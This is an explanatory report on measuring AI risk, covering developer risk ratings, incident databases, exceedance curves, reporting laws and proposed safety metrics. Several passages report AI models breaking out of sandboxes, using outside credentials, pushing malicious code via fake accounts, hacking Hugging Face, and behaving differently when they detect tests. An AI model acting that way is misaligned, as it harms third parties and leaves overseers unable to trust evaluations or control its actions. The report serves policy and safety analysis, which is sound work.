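Greater uncertainty can also be a good reason to raise a risk estimate. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its models have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Its overall estimate is about 1 in 50,000. If an incident leads the company to give the 1-in-1,000 figure a 10% chance of being right, the overall estimate rises to about 1 in 9,000, more than five times higher, even though the company still thinks 1 in 100,000 is by far the most likely figure.

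The November results for Mythos 5.2 were much better on one measure. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checked whether they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.2.

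The trend has not been steady. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model. But its successor, Mythos 5, was the most aggressive model that either Anthropic or AISI tested when they investigated the summer's incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

If harmful attempts in real use fell as much as the sandbox rate did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, expected harm would also fall, unless the other factors in the formula together grew about thirteenfold. Anthropic still kept its rating at low. One reason for caution is that Mythos 5.2 produced text saying it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

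### A developer judging its own models

Anthropic sells the models it rates, and a worse rating could delay a release or discourage customers. In aviation, a government, rather than the airline or the manufacturer, investigates a crash. Anthropic's ratings also have no numbers, so an outsider can't check whether a risk the company calls low is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Anthropic has published a good deal that counts against it, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the company's risk reports in detail, was at first skeptical of them but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low.

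Mowshowitz is less convinced by the reasoning. Anthropic argues in part that it would probably notice if its models were badly misaligned. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he objects that about 141,000 test runs had unintended internet access, and that the company found the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He also thinks that ruling out eight listed ways a model might cause a catastrophe gives little evidence about dangers that aren't on the list. This is a serious weakness in any such list, because the people who write it are most likely to have prepared for the dangers they thought of.

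Outside reviewers have had a limited role. METR independently reviewed the 2025 pilot report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, could have asked for an external review of the August 2026 report but did not.

Outside testing also often comes too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that outsiders have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, while some of the most serious risks arise earlier, when a company uses the model internally. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in the proposal because it hopes to do this work itself, but the Mythos Preview case supports its argument. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of that model, so someone who tested only the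 final version might have seen none of them.

### When a model suspects a test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Software can do this without human-like intentions. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

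AI models now often recognize tests. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

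Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test and that this affects a choice. It found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Mythos Preview's figure of 29% in April isn't comparable, because it measured only whether the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

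In an extreme case, a model might suspect a test in 96% of runs and behave perfectly in all of them. If it still misbehaved in 3.1% of runs overall, it would be misbehaving in about 78% of the runs where it suspected nothing. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, and the 96% and 3.1% come from different tests. But a low overall rate of misbehavior can't rule out this pattern unless testers also know how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

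A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's summer incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. If it would have spared people it believed to be real, the test overstated how dangerous it was. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies.

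Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, forum writer cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognizes tests but gives little or no estimate of how much this changes its behavior.

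Researchers can estimate how test awareness affects a model's behavior by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness and repeating the test. If misbehavior rises sharply, the original result was too reassuring. Anthropic used a version of this method in its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview. The method isn't conclusive, because suppression may change other things about the model and may leave some of the awareness in place.

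## Measures that would reveal the divergence

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices. In its first year the agent does 1 million tasks, 2% of them fail, and no failure can cost more than $10,000. By the third year it does 100 million tasks and only 0.1% fail, but customers now trust it with larger accounts, and one failure can cost up to $100 million. The failure rate has fallen twentyfold, but the number of failures a year has risen from 20,000 to 100,000, and the most that one failure can cost has grown 10,000-fold.

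The table assumes that every failure costs at least $1, that failures ten times as large are ten times rarer (a tail exponent of 1), and that the limit caps the cost of any failure that would have exceeded it.

| Loss of at least | Failures per year, year one | Failures per year, year three | Per million tasks, year one | Per million tasks, year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
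| $100 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| $1 million | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| $100 million | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.00001 |

Every loss that was possible in year one is now 20 times rarer per task. The average loss per task has also fallen, from about 20 cents to 2 cents, so a customer could reasonably conclude that the agent is much safer. Total losses have grown from about $200,000 a year to $1.9 million, but the company could attribute that to doing 100 times as much work.

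The largest recorded loss reflects little of the change. In year three it would typically be around $100,000, ten times the old limit. At that year's volume, about nine years in ten would pass without a loss of $1 million. Only the spending limit reflects the full 10,000-fold increase, and the company can check it in the agent's settings without waiting for an accident.

If the tail were heavier, average losses would also serve as a warning. With an exponent of 0.5, the expected loss per task would rise from about $4 to $20.

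### Measures that start from events

The table above is an exceedance curve at two dates. To draw one for a real industry, you need a list of events above a fixed size, the size of each event, and the amount of use. A threshold in dollars has to rise with inflation. The last two rows would almost always come from a model rather than experience, so a published curve should show where the data end and the model begins.

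The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research center, publishes a simpler pair of figures for each energy source: deaths per gigawatt-year of electricity and deaths in the worst accident. A gigawatt-year is roughly what a large power plant produces in a year. Hydropower in rich countries, for example, has a very low death rate, but the 1975 failure of the Banqiao and Shimantan dams in China killed about 26,000 people, by the institute's count.

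The second figure's weakness is that it may not be comparable across energy sources. For fossil fuels and hydropower, it is generally the largest accident on record, while for nuclear power it is a calculated estimate of how bad an accident could be.

Oil and chemical companies use tiers. In 2010, after the Texas City explosion, the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard called Recommended Practice 754, which sorts process-safety events and warning signs into four levels:

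1. Releases with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or a costly fire, and very large releases even if nobody is hurt.
2. Smaller releases.
3. Challenges to a safety system, such as a tank filled beyond its safe limit.
4. Weaknesses in management, such as overdue inspections.

Companies publish rates for Tiers 1 and 2 per 200,000 hours worked and use Tiers 3 and 4 mainly to manage their own sites. Tiers 3 and 4 can reveal problems before anything escapes, but each site defines its own indicators, so outsiders can't easily compare them. Like injury rates, these figures don't include how much dangerous material is on the site.

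Precursor analysis, used in the nuclear industry, also weights each near miss by its chance of becoming a disaster, though that chance is estimated with a model.

### Measures that start from what is exposed

Other measures can be calculated without accident data. Supplier concentration is the share of customers, or of some critical activity, that depends on one supplier. Economists often combine the shares into one number by squaring and adding them. Three suppliers with 60%, 30% and 10% of a market score 0.46, three equal suppliers score 0.33, and a monopoly scores 1. The score understates concentration if the suppliers depend on the same component, and it gives a hospital's dependence the same weight as a florist's.

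A stress test estimates how much each institution would lose in the same hypothetical disaster. The Federal Reserve, for instance, gives the largest American banks the same severe recession scenario and estimates each bank's losses. Using one scenario makes the results comparable across banks. But the test can't reveal weaknesses that the scenario doesn't affect, and it requires detailed data on what each bank owns and owes.

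Property insurers often estimate two losses for a building, one from a serious fire if the sprinklers work and one from a fire if they fail. They use names such as "probable maximum loss" and "maximum foreseeable loss", though definitions vary between companies. The gap between the two estimates shows how much the owner depends on the sprinklers.

Few estimates of this kind for AI are public. In 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company whose AI agent went wrong, but not thousands of losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake. That is a limit on what insurers can pay rather than an estimate of what a failure would cost. Several insurers also sought permission that year to exclude AI from some policies, which suggests that they find the risk hard to price, but not necessarily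 that they expect large losses.

### The equivalents for AI agents

Each of these measures has a rough equivalent for AI. Most of the data already exist, but different organizations hold them.

| Measure for AI | Closest equivalent elsewhere | Who could supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per action, by severity | Exceedance curves and process-safety tiers | Developers have logs, and customers know what failures cost |
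| Permissions and autonomy | The contents of a plant's tanks | Customers, and developers in part |
| Capability tests | Worst-case release calculations | Developers, government institutes and independent testers |
| Near misses | Precursor analysis | Developers and customers, mostly in private records |
| Dependence on one model | Supplier concentration and stress tests | AI and cloud providers, and insurers that scan their customers |
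| Time to stop or reverse an action | Emergency shutdown drills | Companies that run agents, if they hold drills |

Failures per action is a better measure than failures per task, because tasks are getting longer. Severity is harder to record than frequency. A developer's logs may show that an agent deleted a file, but only the customer knows whether it was a draft or the only copy of a hospital's records. Neither the developer nor the customer can plot an exceedance curve alone, and nobody can plot one for open models that run on private machines.

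For permissions, a company could report how many of its agents can pay, delete, publish or change software without approval, and the most that any of them could spend. Some evidence is already public. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. These findings show what the tools make possible, but not which accounts people connected to them.

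An agent that is good at hacking may escape its limits, so reports need to list its permissions alongside its capability test results. Testers can use the insurers' method of estimating the loss twice, once with the monitors and safeguards working and once with them off. The hacking tests on OpenAI's Astra models covered only the case with them off. To show a trend, testers would also need to run the same test on each new model with the same budget.

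Near misses need to be weighted by how likely each one was to end in a severe loss. Suppose a company that runs AI agents records 50 near misses in a year. In 49 of them, several more safeguards would have had to fail, and the chance of a $100 million loss was 1 in 100,000. In the other, an employee happened to catch a payment just before it went out, and the chance was 1 in 100. The probabilities add up to about 0.0105, and 95% of that comes from the one close call. If the company records 100 near misses the following year, all of the milder kind, the count doubles but the estimated risk falls by about 90%.

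Dependence on one model is hard to see from outside, because many products with different names run on the same few models. An insurer or regulator could ask banks or hospitals which model each important service uses and what they would do without it for three days. The insurer or regulator could also ask what would happen if every copy of the model made the same mistake for an hour.

The time it takes to stop an agent may be the most neglected measure, and it directly affects the worst case. Suppose the limit in the example is $100 million because the agent can move $10 million an hour and staff would need ten hours to notice and stop it. If they could stop it within six minutes, it could move only $1 million, even with the same model and error rate. The worst case also depends on whether people can undo the harm, since a bank can sometimes recall a transfer but nobody can recall a leaked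 document.

### Incident databases

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors catalog reported harms, mostly from news stories. It listed 1,597 incidents by July 27, 2026. Editors added 109 between February and April, although some had happened earlier (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

That is about 36 a month. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor that added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The ninefold difference probably comes more from how each project collects and counts reports than from any change in AI between the two dates. The OECD monitor also includes "hazards", in which nothing has gone wrong yet, so news coverage of AI risks could raise its total without any accidents. It classified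 a news story about the growing risk of AI-assisted attacks on banks as a hazard, and a December 2026 entry covers Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closer to providing the data for an exceedance curve, because it rates the severity of each AIID incident. It scores 13 categories of harm on five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A language model assigns the ratings, which match a consensus of human experts about as often as two experts' ratings match each other. Comparing the number of incidents at each level from year to year would show whether severe ones are becoming a larger share.

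These ratings are a limited measure of total harm. The AI Incident Database does not treat a level in one category as equal to the same level in another, so a "severe" privacy violation and a "severe" injury can't be plotted on the same axis. One incident can also appear in several categories. The ratings leave out harm that builds up across many small events, such as lost jobs.

MIT reported that, in an earlier version of the tracker, incidents with moderate or severe harm in more than one category almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The increase could mean that worst-case harm is growing, but it could also come from wider use of AI, more news coverage or both.

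The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the shares involving fraud and deliberate harm rose. A category's share can fall even as its number of incidents rises. If 50 of 100 incidents have this cause one year and 100 of 300 do a few years later, the share falls from 50% to 33% while the number doubles. None of the three projects has data on how much people used AI, so none can calculate an incident rate.

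Near misses seldom make the news, so databases built from news reports omit most of them. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents to include events that could have caused harm, which would cover near misses. Companies might report near misses more readily in private. In 2025 the nonprofit MITRE opened a site where companies can confidentially share reports of attacks on their AI systems, but outsiders can't use confidential reports to measure a trend.

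The United States had no central government database for tracking corporate AI threats as of December 2025, when the nonprofit Future Society proposed one (Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025)).

### Four incidents in company filings

Listed companies have to tell investors about important risks, so their filings are a possible check on news reports. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 American companies, then searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports for the year after each incident.

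Only 4 of the 307 incidents appeared in the filings by name or clear description. Another 3 appeared only through a lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278, the company wrote in general terms about a similar technology or harm, and for the other 22, the filings contained no related language. Of the 278, only 84 had passages that matched both the technology and the type of harm.

The incidents that companies did disclose mostly had large financial effects or led to formal legal action. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless car company, Cruise. Severity made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed an incident. They disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, but with so few disclosures, the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

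These omissions don't show that any company broke the law. Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and an incident that badly hurts a few outsiders may hardly affect the finances of a company as large as Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. The study also excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private, as OpenAI and Anthropic were for most or all of the period. Filings therefore reflect how AI failures affect shareholders, but are a poor record of the harm to everyone else.

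### Reporting laws

New laws require some developers to report incidents directly to governments. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The definition generally excludes near misses because each of these requires harm to have happened.

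The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Two incidents at OpenAI have raised questions about what companies must report under the EU rules. In the summer of 2026, the company's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the rules might not cover similar ones in the future. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the other incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not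 entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. Its yearly summaries begin in 2028, and the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

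Both California and New York set a high bar. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury.
- Loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
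- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can cover a near miss. If the hypothetical agent service lost $100 million through an honest mistake without hurting anyone, the company would not have to report it, even though that is the worst failure the service could have. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project would probably not have counted either, since it injured nobody, took place during a hacking test and deceived outsiders instead of the developer.

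*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face fell outside the state's law. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

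A definition this narrow will probably produce almost no reports in most years. Their absence would be weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three a short record without disasters rules out only high rates of disaster. The reports would also contain too little information to measure a trend. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A regulator could not learn from these how much work the model had done, which permissions it had, or how long people took to stop it.

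A less noticed provision may be more useful. New York requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. California has a similar reporting channel. These summaries could reveal changes in worst-case capacity before an accident occurs, but they are confidential, and each developer chooses its own method.

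Because severe incidents are rare, states would learn more by pooling the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

Disclosure rules also depend on enforcement. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

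Matias and Zhang object to how New York decides which models to cover. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but an agent built on a smaller open model can also do harm. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would base coverage on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and would extend reporting to the companies that deploy it. Their approach matches the sources of worst-case harm much better than a threshold based on training computation, but it would be harder to enforce because thousands of companies deploy agents and only a few train the largest models.

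### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. People then improve the number, but not necessarily what it was supposed to measure.

The failure rate is the easiest measure to improve without preventing any failures. If the invented service added 100 million trivial tasks that never fail, its rate would halve, from 0.1% to 0.05%, with as many failures as before. Staff could also record serious failures as minor ones. Even with honest reporting, a company can meet a target while neglecting risks that the target doesn't cover, as BP's reliance on injury rates showed.

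A company could meet a target for the largest permission by splitting that permission among several agents. The service, for example, could replace one agent that controls $100 million with 1,000 copies that control $100,000 each. The largest permission would fall 1,000-fold, but a fake invoice that fooled every copy could still cost $100 million. Companies therefore also need to add up permissions across all copies of a model. Similarly, a customer would understate concentration by counting two products as alternatives when both run on the same model.

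Capability tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. A developer that wants a low score, to avoid stricter rules, can give the model poor tools or too few attempts. One that wants a high score can train the model on similar problems. Outside testers with a fixed budget would make both less likely, although they can't fully solve the problem of models that recognize when they are being tested.

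Near-miss reports are especially easy to distort because they depend on people volunteering bad news. A manager with a target to meet can lower the count by discouraging reports or raise it by collecting trivial ones. American aviation reduces underreporting by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations. AI has no established equivalent. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

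Deadlines can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company that rarely searches its logs may never trigger the deadline. Anthropic took about seven months to find an unauthorized intrusion by one of its models. Regulators could ask companies how much of their records they searched as well as what they found.

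Drills and stress tests are much less useful if staff know the date or the scenario in advance. A maximum-loss estimate is easy to lower by choosing a mild scenario, so a regulator or insurer should set the scenario.

### A short set to start with

Five figures, published every year on the same definitions, would cover most of what the industries above found useful:

1. Failures per million actions at several fixed levels of severity, along with the total number of actions.
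2. The most that one agent, and all copies of its model together, could cost under their current permissions, with safeguards working and with safeguards off.
3. The time staff needed to stop every copy in an unannounced drill, and the share of its actions they could reverse.
4. The share of hospitals, banks, utilities and other critical services that depend on each underlying model.
5. Near misses, weighted by the chance that each would have become a disaster.

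Independent capability tests would have to support the second figure.

If companies would publish only two of the five measures, the first two would be best because they describe both ends of the exceedance curve. The invented service would report that failures fell from 20,000 to 1,000 per million tasks (or the equivalent per action) and that the largest possible loss from one failure rose from $10,000 to $100 million. It could produce both numbers from its own logs and settings, plus its customers' estimates of what each failure cost. The fourth measure is the hardest for any one company to provide, so a regulator or a group of insurers would have to collect it.
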